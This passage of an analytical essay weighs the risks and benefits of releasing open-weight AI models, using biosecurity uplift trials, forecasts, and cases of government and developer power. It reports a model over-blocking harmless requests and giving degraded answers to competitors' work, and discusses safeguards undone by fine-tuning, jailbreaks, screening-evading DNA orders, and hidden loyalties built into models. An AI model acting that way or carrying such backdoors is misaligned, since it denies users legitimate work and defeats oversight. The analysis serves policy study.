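The success rate was thus 20% among everyone who requested materials, but 41% among those with a workable approach. The models had often given wrong advice at this point, which required no manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and answer badly written questions better.

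If good advice had given all 60 people a workable approach, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because people who found a workable approach despite bad advice may also have been better at lab work. Of the 29 people with a workable approach, 17 still failed. So bad advice explains part of the disappointing result, and lack of practice or time probably explains much of the rest. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work.

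SecureBio has also criticised the idea of tacit knowledge itself. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people use the term for skills that vary widely in difficulty. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. Jia and colleagues accept that this expert judgement is a real barrier, but think the simplest route to misuse doesn't require it. They point to the thousands of students, some still at school, who compete each year to engineer organisms. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, make a similar argument from the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb.

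These examples show that determined amateurs can learn difficult procedures, but students usually have teachers, and building a bomb is different from making a virus. The Active Site trial is better evidence and partly supports each side. The organisers expected growing cells to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group taught themselves to do it. However, only about one in seventeen participants across both groups completed the three core tasks.

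### Work at a computer, and help for experts

AI helps much more with work done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 beginners difficult problems from eight sets of biology questions and exercises, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to just over 17% with AI.

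The paper reports an odds ratio of 4.16, but its summary describes this as being 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the phrase. Odds compare the chance of being right with the chance of being wrong, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, which is between three and four times the original. This is still a large effect, and the interval around the odds ratio (2.63 to 6.87) is well above 1.

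On a test of practical virology, beginners with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for beginners without it and 22.2% for experts using the internet. The models alone often scored higher than the beginners using them. AI gave no advantage on one long exercise, in which the researchers had given everyone the key paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is why, although mistakes in how they ran the exercise make the result less reliable. If they are right, much of AI's benefit came from helping beginners find information, and a beginner who already had the right paper would gain less.

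Both studies used models from around the middle of 2025, so their results differ mostly because one tested answering questions and the other tested laboratory work, both of which an attacker has to do.

Developers also test whether their models help experts, and they publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In trials that Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with doctorates planned a biological attack scenario or virology work on paper, and scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI against 0.37 with only the internet. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, participants in a virology planning trial averaged 4.3 critical errors with that model, 6.6 with the earlier Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the still earlier Opus 4.5, so progress was not steady. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In a separate trial on catastrophic scenarios, the judges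 found no plan that was both much improved by AI and likely to succeed.

Anthropic judged that the later Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The company did not think the model could replace the rare experts an attacker would need to develop a new one, though it was somewhat uncertain about this.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers. The Active Site trial found no such pattern, but all its participants were fairly inexperienced. The question matters a lot for the overall risk because so many people have some scientific training.

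### From uplift to annual risk

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) builds a simple model to turn test results into a yearly risk. The model covers only attacks by individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. Righetti, who was also a senior author of the Active Site trial, considers a hypothetical AI that passes two thresholds: it enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and it helps people draw up attack plans that experts would find satisfactory.

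The table gives Righetti's central estimates for three groups of people. The last column is the product of the others, which is the expected number of attempts per year by people with the necessary skill. Each cell shows the figure without such an AI, then the figure with it.

| Group | People | Could make the virus | Would try in a given year, per million who could | Expected attempts per year |
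|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with doctorates | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.009 → 0.018 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.006 → 0.132 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.002 → 0.040 |

Righetti then excludes attackers who would be caught or stopped, and gives each remaining attack about a one-in-five chance of growing into an epidemic. The central estimate is that such an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people. On these estimates, AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from about 2,000 a year to 14,000. These figures come from simulations that draw each quantity from a range, so multiplying the central estimates only roughly reproduces them. Six experts and five superforecasters (generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the work.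 Their median estimates of the yearly chance were somewhat lower, at 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it.

In the table, specialists make up about half of the expected attempts without AI, but ordinary graduates make up about 70% with AI. An uplift that sounds modest can matter a lot because the number of capable people would rise by hundreds of thousands if even a small share of beginners succeeded.

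The 1.0% applies only if an AI passes the thresholds, so it isn't an estimate of today's risk. The Active Site trial didn't show that the models of 2025 had passed them. At the top of the trial's range, AI would have raised completion of the core tasks by about nine percentage points, close to Righetti's ten, but those tasks were easier than making influenza from start to finish. The models of 2025 were therefore probably below the threshold, but we can't tell from the trial how far below, or whether the models of 2026 are below it too.

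Even if an AI did pass, Righetti's 90% interval for the risk runs from 0.15% to 13%. One of the least certain inputs is how many people would attempt an attack. Righetti assumes that, without AI help, about one in 33 million capable graduates would try in a given year. Such attacks are so rare that past cases are little guide, and if the true figure were ten times higher or lower, the final risk would change by nearly the same factor. Ana and Ben could agree about every experiment described so far and still be a factor of ten apart because they disagree about how many people want to cause mass death. That disagreement would be factual, but a better laboratory trial wouldn't settle it.

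A larger survey reached similar numbers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. This is a broader category than Righetti's lone attackers. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most respondents didn't expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

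Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk was already 1.5%. They probably would not all have stood by that figure. They may have seen the test as a sign of a much more capable AI than o3 turned out to be when beginners used it. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that a later panel, which knew the Active Site results, expected even a fivefold uplift in the laboratory to only about double the risk.

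The survey also asked about safeguards. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, but at 0.4% if governments and companies also adopted two sets of measures. One was a legal requirement for companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The other included a requirement that the most advanced models stay closed, though the summary in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* calls it simply "LLM safeguards".

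Both sides of the open-weights dispute can therefore cite the 0.4% figure. A safety advocate can point out that the experts' safer scenario had no open frontier models. An openness advocate can reply that checks on DNA orders may account for most of the drop, and that those checks work whichever model the customer used. But the checks may not always work, because AI models are getting better at designing orders that evade them. The best open model scored 46% on a SecureBio test of this ability in November 2026.

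### The part that release adds

Righetti's model and the survey mainly estimate what AI adds to the risk. A decision about open weights depends on what the release adds, which could be much less. Suppose s is the share of AI's added risk that exists only because of a particular release. On Righetti's central estimates, an AI that passes the thresholds adds 0.85 percentage points of risk per year, so for each year in which the release makes a difference,

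**p = s × 0.85%**

The four people in the earlier examples had break-even probabilities of 0.015% (Dev), 0.15% (Ana), 0.35% (Ben) and 1.8% (Carla). If we apply those figures to a single year, their verdicts depend heavily on s.

| Share due to release (s) | Added risk (p) | Who would release the model |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.85% | Carla |
| 10% | 0.085% | Carla, Ben and Ana |
| 1% | 0.0085% | All four |

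People who agree about how dangerous AI is can still disagree about marginal risk, meaning how much of that danger open release adds. Here that disagreement is enough to change three of the four verdicts. The marginal risk depends on how well closed developers guard their own models, which open models people already have, and what knowledge the new model contains.

Closed models did not seem well guarded in 2025. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of the people with AI, who mostly used closed models, gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. They were answering test questions rather than trying to build a weapon, and some may have had difficulty without mentioning it. But if an attacker can get the same answers from a closed model, releasing an open one adds little.

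Closed models have since become harder to misuse. Anthropic gives only vetted people and organisations direct access to Mythos 5.1, and puts biological safeguards on Fable 5.1, the public version. Fasano and colleagues found that the simple techniques that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards failed on Anthropic's models. As closed developers improve their safeguards, s goes up, and so does the marginal risk of releasing the same open model, even though that model hasn't changed.

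Training an open model to refuse harmful requests isn't enough to prevent misuse. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that fine-tuning can consistently undo such safeguards within a few hundred steps.

### Compared with which models?

Reflection AI, which signed the July letter, published the most detailed recent test of an open model's biological risk in November. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's first open model, Beam, with 12 other open models. On a test about dangerous human pathogens, all 13 beat the experts' reference score of 31%, and Beam scored highest at 61%. Beam also refused 64.6% of high-risk biological requests, while ten of the others refused no more than 35.9%.

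Reflection AI also ran a small trial with 20 people with no scientific education. Each had five hours to write a plan for recreating a historical pandemic virus, using only Beam or only Kimi K3. An expert graded the plans. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but 17 of the 20 scored zero. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

The company concluded that neither model gives beginners material uplift. The trial can't show that, because it had no group using only the internet, and the company says the results aren't statistically significant. The trial does suggest that most beginners won't get far in an afternoon. But the person who scored 56 may matter more than the 17 who scored zero, since one successful attacker is enough to cause an epidemic. Ten people per group is far too few to estimate how common such people are. Reflection AI says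 it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", largely because comparable open models already existed. This is a reasonable use of marginal risk. Anyone who wanted a dangerous open model in November could already download Kimi K3, so withholding Beam would have protected hardly anyone.

But every developer can use the same argument, and each new release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose each of ten successive models gives an attacker 10% more help than the one before. Each adds little to what people already have, but the tenth gives about 2.6 times as much help as the model that preceded the first. Tse and colleagues' warning that small additions to risk can build up applies here, and comparing each model with existing open models hides the build-up. A comparison with a world in which all open models stopped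 at a certain level would reveal it. No single developer can bring about that world, though governments might be able to if they acted together.

The releases that matter most are therefore those of models clearly more capable than the ones people can already download. Kimi K3 was probably one of these. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the British and American testing institutes prepared before Moonshot published the weights, focused on hacking.

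Open models tend to catch up with closed ones within months, so testing closed models gives some warning of what open models may soon be able to do. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's model scored higher on three of four tests of biological knowledge than any model SecureBio had previously tested.

### Models that never learned the dangerous parts

Developers may be able to release a capable model that contains little information about biological weapons. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents related to dangerous biology from the training data, then trained several small models from scratch. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents, and in some versions they used a second program to check the flagged ones and keep more of the harmless biology. The strictest filter removed 8% to 10% of the documents, and filtering took less than 1%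 of the computing power used for training.

The filtered models did poorly on questions about dangerous biology and as well as before on everything else. More importantly, the filtering still worked after O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text related to biological threats, over 10,000 steps. That is more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand.

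A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone gives it the relevant documents, for instance through a search tool. Other safeguards helped, but none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that both supplied documents and trained the model further. So filtering would do more to stop a beginner who depends on the model's own knowledge than someone who knows enough to find the right papers. The models tested were also small, with 6.9 billion parameters against Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. A much more capable model might work out some of what the filter removed.

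Developers of biological models, which work with genes and proteins, already rely on filtering training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Evo 2, whose developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans and related organisms. Researchers have since improved some of its dangerous abilities by training it on the missing genomes. Earlier work on small language models was more encouraging, because filtering reduced unwanted knowledge more in the larger models tested.

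Filtering could ease the dispute more than most other measures, because it lowers p while keeping nearly all the benefits of openness. Ana could support releasing a well-filtered model without changing her values. But filtering only helps if developers use it. Reflection AI filtered duplicates, personal information and sexual content out of Beam's training data, and says it will filter for particular kinds of harm in future models. An openness advocate who studies vaccines might also object that filtering removes knowledge that defenders need.

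### Whether wide access favours defenders

The remaining link in the chain is defence. If open models helped defenders enough, p could even be negative. Microsoft and the other signatories of the July letter base much of their case for safety on defence.

Their example is cybersecurity, where the argument is strong. People who find a flaw in a program can often fix it within days and send the fix to millions of computers. A model that finds flaws helps both attackers and defenders, but defenders can run it on their own code first.

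Amodei warned in the reply for Anthropic that defence may be much slower than attack in biology, and gave the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to produce Covid vaccines. A software update can't fix a weakness in the human immune system, and even a vaccine that AI designed in an afternoon would need trials, factories and people willing to take it.

Amodei seems to be right that the argument from software doesn't carry over to biology, but this doesn't show that attackers have the overall advantage there. They have to get materials, skill and time without being noticed. Several of the best defences, such as checks on DNA orders, stockpiles of protective equipment and better ventilation, don't depend on speed because they can be in place before anyone knows which virus is coming. Whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI depends partly on how much governments spend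 on these defences.

Defenders can also have a model without everyone having it. A closed developer can identify vaccine companies and public health agencies and give them special access, as Anthropic does for vetted users. The case for open weights as a biological defence is strongest for defenders whom special access wouldn't serve, such as a university in a poor country that would be left out, or a government that doesn't want its epidemic research to depend on an American company. The letter doesn't discuss biology, so it doesn't cover how many such defenders there are or what they would achieve.

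Amodei doesn't claim to know the answer either. He thinks it "at least as likely" that wide access would favour attackers, and would leave the question to testing. But a trial can measure how much a model helps a beginner in a laboratory, not how quickly a country could produce a vaccine or whether companies that sell DNA will check their orders. Two people could accept the same test results and still expect different numbers of epidemics, because one has more confidence in those defences.

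## How likely closed developers and governments are to abuse their power

The other probability in dispute is q, the amount by which releasing a model lowers the chance that a gatekeeper abuses its power. Ben put it at 0.2% and Ana at 0.05%. It has two parts:

**q = a × r**

Here, a is the chance of a serious abuse if the developer keeps the model closed, and r is the share of that chance that release would remove. Most arguments about gatekeepers are about a. But someone who is certain that companies and governments will behave badly should still have a low q if open weights wouldn't stop them. The value of r can be negative, because a release may help the abuser.

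The likelihood of abuse and how much open weights would help both depend on the kind of abuse. Someone who distrusts closed developers and governments may be worried about a company doubling its prices or a president cancelling elections, and open weights do much more to protect against the price increase.

### Prices, lock-in and refusals

A downloadable model limits what closed developers can charge, because anyone with suitable computers can offer it to the public for less. Krikorian (2026) reports in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect only about 4% of the money. If both figures cover the same market, customers pay roughly twelve times as much for the same amount of work from a closed model. Some of that gap probably reflects quality, and some may come from companies that run open models on their own machines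 and pay no one for access. Still, customers who find closed models too expensive can use open ones instead.

They may find it hard to leave, though. Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the July letter, thinks power is moving from the model to the software around it, which controls what an AI application can see, remember and do. He compares this with tractors that farmers owned but could not fully control, because the manufacturer controlled the software. A company could likewise be free to choose among open models and still be stuck with one supplier that holds years of its assistant's memory. Open weights don't make it easier to switch unless the surrounding software and the stored memory are portable too.

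Closed developers also decide what their models will refuse to do. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the cybersecurity filters to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the model also gave degraded answers to questions about building powerful AI, the work that Anthropic's competitors do. After Anthropic reversed a contested decision, Konwinski (2026) wrote in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that the company's real mistake was to assume "the decision was theirs to make".

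Open weights are a strong check on refusals because anyone with a copy of the model can train it not to refuse. Safety advocates fear this same ability. The technique that lets a hospital remove a foolish restriction also lets a criminal remove a sensible one, so this feature of open models raises both q and p.

High prices and annoying refusals are much less serious than the abuse that Ana and Ben scored at 10,000. Avoiding them belongs mostly with the ordinary benefits of release, B, and counting cheaper software both there and as protection from tyranny would count it twice.

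### Surveillance and the quarrel with the Pentagon

The best-documented clash between a closed developer and a government began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

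Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating for a contract with the company while calling it a danger, which made the stated fear of sabotage hard to believe. But in September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel supply chain risk designation, which Anthropic had challenged under a different law. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in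 military operations. The dissenting judge did not think the law covered a contractor that was open about its terms.

Two courts looked at largely the same events and disagreed about whether the government had abused its power. People who argue about AI can likewise agree on everything that happened and still count different numbers of abuses.

The case is evidence that an American government will threaten severe penalties to get AI without limits on surveillance, though it doesn't show that the government has used Claude for mass surveillance. The limits gave little protection. The court found that they existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

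Open weights protect the privacy of what people do with a model, because someone who runs one at home leaves no record with a company. Anthropic, by contrast, keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts at misuse, and a government may be able to demand any records a company keeps. But mass surveillance mostly draws on other data, such as phone records and camera footage. An open model suits a government that wants to analyse such data, because there is no supplier who might object. So r may be slightly negative here, but probably not very negative, since Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

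### What the government did about Claude Fable 5

*Fable's Return and Fallout* says the US government banned Fable 5. The order was narrower than a ban, but its effect was much the same.

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026: Fable 5 for general use, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for trusted partners in cyber defence. On 12 June, the US government sent the company an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality right away, so it switched both models off for everyone. It says the directive did not explain the national security concern in any detail.

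Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including the Chinese open model Kimi K2.7, found the same weaknesses, and every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with access to those models could check it.

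On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fortune (2026) noted that the Commerce Department did not mention changing the restrictions on Fable 5 in its letter. Those restrictions ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. The filter blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Sobhan (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

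The government therefore controlled who could use the model without ever taking possession of it, first by excluding foreigners and then by approving a list of users. OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request that month, and some European lawmakers began to speak of an American "kill switch". Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* told clients to consider whether they now needed to check their users' nationality, which would mean collecting more information about those users.

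An openness advocate can reasonably take this as the best evidence so far for a high q. Customers around the world lost access to a model in one evening because of a single letter, over an ability that other models apparently shared. Nobody could have done that to Kimi K2.7, because people already had copies. Willison thinks the signatories of the July letter had reason to worry about government limits after what happened to Fable 5.

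But people who fell back on Kimi K2.7 would have had a weaker model. Open weights preserve access to models that are already published, which usually trail the frontier by some months. They do less to protect access to the next model, because a government can order an American company not to publish weights as easily as it can order one to shut off a service. Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. A compulsory version would apply to open models before their weights are published, after which no one can recall them.

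Anthropic objected to how the government acted, but it wants the state to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair legal process. People who agree will see the June order as a clumsy use of a necessary power, which the government corrected within three weeks. Others will think the government learned from the order how easily it could turn off a model.

### A small group with a very capable AI

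The abuses so far have involved today's AI. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider future AI in their 2025 paper *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Davidson discusses in an interview with Filan (2025), *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Someone who wants to seize a country has always needed the help of many people, including soldiers to hold the streets and officials to keep the state running. Their ability to refuse is one of democracy's main protections. If AI could do their work, a small group or even one person might no longer need them.

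The paper describes three ways this could happen. In one, a head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state. Open weights do little to prevent this, because an army that has a model's weights can train the model to obey in this way without needing a developer who could refuse.

In another scenario, the leaders of an AI company build a hidden loyalty to themselves into a model that others then use, perhaps in military robots. Publishing the weights would let many outsiders look for the loyalty, and they might find what a single auditor missed. But they might also miss it if the model behaves normally until it receives some rare signal. The company could also publish a model without the loyalty while supplying the army with a different one.

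The remaining route is exclusive access, where a few people inside a company or government have AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion, and use it to build up power until they can take over. Open weights help most against this route because they give everyone else comparable AI. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, also thinks open models could make an excessive concentration of power in the AI industry less likely, because more people could do research without relying on a handful of rich companies.

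Two things limit this protection. First, the group may keep its newest models to itself, and if AI is speeding up the development of AI, a lead of a few months could matter far more than it does today. Second, releasing weights doesn't redistribute computing power. Suppose a company and its opponents have identical weights, but the company has enough chips to run a million copies and its opponents can run only ten thousand. The company then has a workforce a hundred times larger, and the more the outcome depends on the number of workers, the less it helps its opponents that their workers are equally good.

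Hadshar also worries about a slower path that involves no coup. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, she says that courts, elections and other checks developed over centuries to work at human speed, and that an elite with a vast and very fast AI workforce might get around them. Widespread open models could help by giving journalists, opposition parties and small countries fast AI workers of their own, though these groups would still need the chips to run them.

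### An authoritarian government in the lead

Amodei's main fear is an authoritarian government with AI more powerful than America's. In the July post for Anthropic, he called open weights "irrelevant" to that threat. The scenario makes r close to zero by construction, since a government building a model in secret wouldn't stop just because its citizens could download an open one.

Amodei seems to be right about the secret model, but the models others have still matter somewhat. If the second-best models in the world were open, countries without an AI industry could defend themselves with something nearly as good as the leader's, without asking the US government. But the authoritarian government could also study American open weights and build on them. This would save it years of work if it were behind the US, but add little if it were ahead. So whether r is positive or negative depends on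 who is ahead, and Amodei would rather settle who is ahead with controls on chips.

That remedy would leave the strongest models with a few American companies and the government that regulates them, which many openness advocates consider the more immediate danger. Amodei also worries about AI abuses within democracies, and called for a hard line against them in a January 2026 essay that became part of the record in the Pentagon case. A month later his company was refusing Hegseth's terms. He and the openness advocates could probably agree on a fairly high value for a. They disagree about whose abuse is most likely and how publishing a model would affect it.

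### A forecast, and what it implies

The closest thing to a published forecast of AI-enabled seizures of power comes from a survey that closed two days before the Fable order. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports how many of the world's ten largest economies AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public expected to be authoritarian in 2040. The median expert expected about two, the number that the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index currently classes as authoritarian (China and Russia).

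The experts also gave forecasts assuming that AI progresses rapidly enough by 2030 to match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. In that case, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that two of the other eight would turn authoritarian by 2040, and a 5% chance that at least three would.

These numbers are large, but they measure something broader than abuse by gatekeepers. A democracy can collapse because of a war or a demagogue who has no special access to AI. The published highlights don't include a matching figure for slow progress, so we can't subtract one from the other to find AI's contribution. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) asked more than 350 foreign policy experts how concentrated AI capabilities would be in 2035 and how coherent the rules for them would be. More than 80% had low expectations of the rules. Weak rules and concentrated capabilities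 would make abuse easier, but CFR did not ask how likely abuse was.

The 25% is still useful as a rough ceiling for a. Spread over the fourteen years to 2040, it comes to about 2% a year. If releasing a model removed a tenth of that risk for a year, q would be 0.2%, as Ben estimates, and if it removed a fortieth, q would be 0.05%, as Ana estimates. Ana and Ben could therefore accept the same forecast and disagree only about r, which the forecasters did not estimate.

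If everything else stayed the same, Ana would switch to supporting release if q were above 1.1%, which would mean that release removes more than half of the 2% risk. Dev, who gives catastrophe ten times its ordinary weight, would switch only if q were above 11.9%. That is several times the entire risk, so new evidence about gatekeepers is unlikely to change his mind.

Ben's view is more sensitive to q than he might expect, and it depends more on the direction of the effect than on its exact size. He favours release by a comfortable margin, but he would oppose it if q fell below −0.1%, meaning he thought a release made such a collapse about a twentieth more likely. He might think so if he decided that open models mostly help governments watch and control people.

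### What could count as evidence

Researchers could run a randomised trial on the risk of biological weapons, but not on the risk that closed developers or governments will abuse their power, because nobody can randomly assign countries to live with open or closed models for twenty years. The worst abuses are also too rare to estimate their frequency from past cases, and the people who plan them hide what they are doing. Someone who plans to seize power behaves well while others can still stop them, so a clean record is weaker evidence that a developer or government can be trusted than that a bridge is safe.

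Closed developers' present conduct is also flawed evidence of how they would behave without open models, because they already compete with them. If their prices are fair and their terms tolerable, this may be because they are trustworthy or because their customers can leave. The first explanation supports restricting open models and the second supports keeping them available, but only a world without open models would show which is right.

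Smaller questions are easier to answer:

- Economists can compare the price of a closed service before and after an open model of similar quality appears.
- Researchers can send the same harmless requests to many models and count the refusals.
- The 19 days without Fable 5 were a natural experiment. Records of how many customers switched to open models, and how much of their work they could continue, would give an idea of r for a government shutdown.
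- To test the value of inspection, researchers can train a hidden loyalty into a model on purpose, then see how often auditors find it with the weights and without them. This comes nearest to a controlled trial, though it covers only one of the three routes to a coup.

The best evidence of the larger abuses will probably come from documents that someone was required to produce. The public knows about Hegseth's ultimatum in detail because Anthropic sued and the government had to hand over its file. The entire justification for the penalties in that file was four pages long. Laws could require governments to publish their orders to AI companies, with reasons, and require companies to log how their own leaders use unreleased models. Such laws would make *a* easier to estimate and might also lower it.

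As with break-even probabilities, it would help to decide beforehand what counts as evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 50% chance that the US, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. The Fable order did not qualify, because the model had already been out for three days. Without a definition written in advance, people who expected government interference would surely have claimed the order as a correct prediction. Ana and Ben could likewise name the events in the next two years that would raise or lower their estimates of how likely abuse of power is.

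### The same fear with a different remedy

Many safety advocates would accept everything that openness advocates say about how likely closed developers and governments are to abuse their power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think AI could let one person take over an established democracy, which is as pessimistic a view of those who control AI as anyone in the dispute holds. Some safety advocates have another reason to worry about such abuse, because they also fear an AI takeover. A group that used AI to seize power would have to trust it with weapons and institutions, and might later lose control of it.

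But they want to constrain gatekeepers, while openness advocates want people to be able to do without gatekeepers. Their paper recommends that companies adopt and enforce rules against using AI to grab power, audit models for hidden loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several parties that can watch one another. It also recommends that governments oversee the companies and buy AI for critical purposes from more than one supplier. Giving a legislature, the courts and rival companies access to the best models would prevent any single group from having exclusive access, without giving access to a lone terrorist.

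If shared access already provided three quarters of the protection that Ben expects from open weights, the q he could attribute to release would fall from 0.2% to 0.05%. He would still favour release, because he thinks the danger of catastrophe is tiny. Someone with Ben's distrust of gatekeepers and Ana's estimate of that danger would readily choose shared access.

The weakness of shared access is that somebody has to decide who gets it. In the last days of June 2026, the US government decided which organisations could use Mythos 5. It approved defenders of American networks first, which was sensible if the aim was to protect those networks. But a government planning to abuse its power could leave out whoever was likely to resist. Nobody has to approve the users of published weights, and this advantage remains even if shared access works well while the people in charge are honest.

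## Whether any added risk of catastrophe is acceptable

Even if Ana and Ben agreed on both p and q, they would still have to decide whether the remaining risk was worth taking. People weigh a small chance of enormous harm by different rules, so the same estimate can lead them to opposite decisions.

### One estimate under four rules

Suppose everyone agrees that releasing a model would add a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. As before, the catastrophe counts as a loss of 10,000, and everything in favour of release adds up to 35.

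The simplest rule is to compare expected values, which is the earlier inequality with no extra weight on catastrophe (w = 1). A 0.1% chance of losing 10,000 is an expected loss of 10, so release has a net expected benefit of 25.

The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks a rational person may be more cautious. Under her rule, risk-weighted expected utility, the weight of an outcome depends partly on the chance of getting something better, as Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*. The blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) reaches the rule by rewriting expected value. We start with the worst outcome, then add each possible improvement multiplied by the chance of doing at least that well. The worst result of release is 35 − 10,000 = −9,965, and there is a 99.9% chance of doing 10,000 better:

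**−9,965 + 0.999 × 10,000 = +25**

Buchak adjusts the 0.999 probability of avoiding catastrophe with a function that reflects the person's attitude to risk. Squaring it gives about 0.998 and lowers the balance to +15. Raising it to the tenth power gives about 0.990 and a balance of −65. Dev gets the same answer by giving catastrophe ten times its ordinary weight.

Someone who used the tenth power for every decision would be absurdly timid, valuing a coin flip for £100 at about 10p. But a different function could take ten percentage points off for the first 1% chance of the worst outcome and treat other probabilities almost normally. Someone using it would value the coin flip at about £45 and still refuse the release. So Dev can be consistent without being timid in daily life, as long as he is willing to treat rare disasters as a special case.

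A risk cap forbids any action whose chance of catastrophe exceeds a fixed level, whatever its benefits. A cap of one in 10,000 would rule out this release.

The last rule is to take precautions when harm cannot be undone. A developer that withholds a model's weights this year can publish them next year, but it can't take them back once they are published. Suppose the 0.1% is an average, with a 95% chance that the model adds no risk and a 5% chance that it adds 2%. A one-year study would show which is true, but the delay would lose 3 of the 35 points. Releasing now is worth 25 points, while waiting is worth 95% of 32, or about 30, because the developer would publish only if the study found no added risk. Even someone who cares only about expected value should therefore wait. If the study couldn't distinguish the two cases, waiting would only lose 3 points.

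The table shows what happens if the benefits, and the cost of delay, are ten times larger.

| Rule | Benefits of 35 | Benefits of 350 |
|---|---|---|
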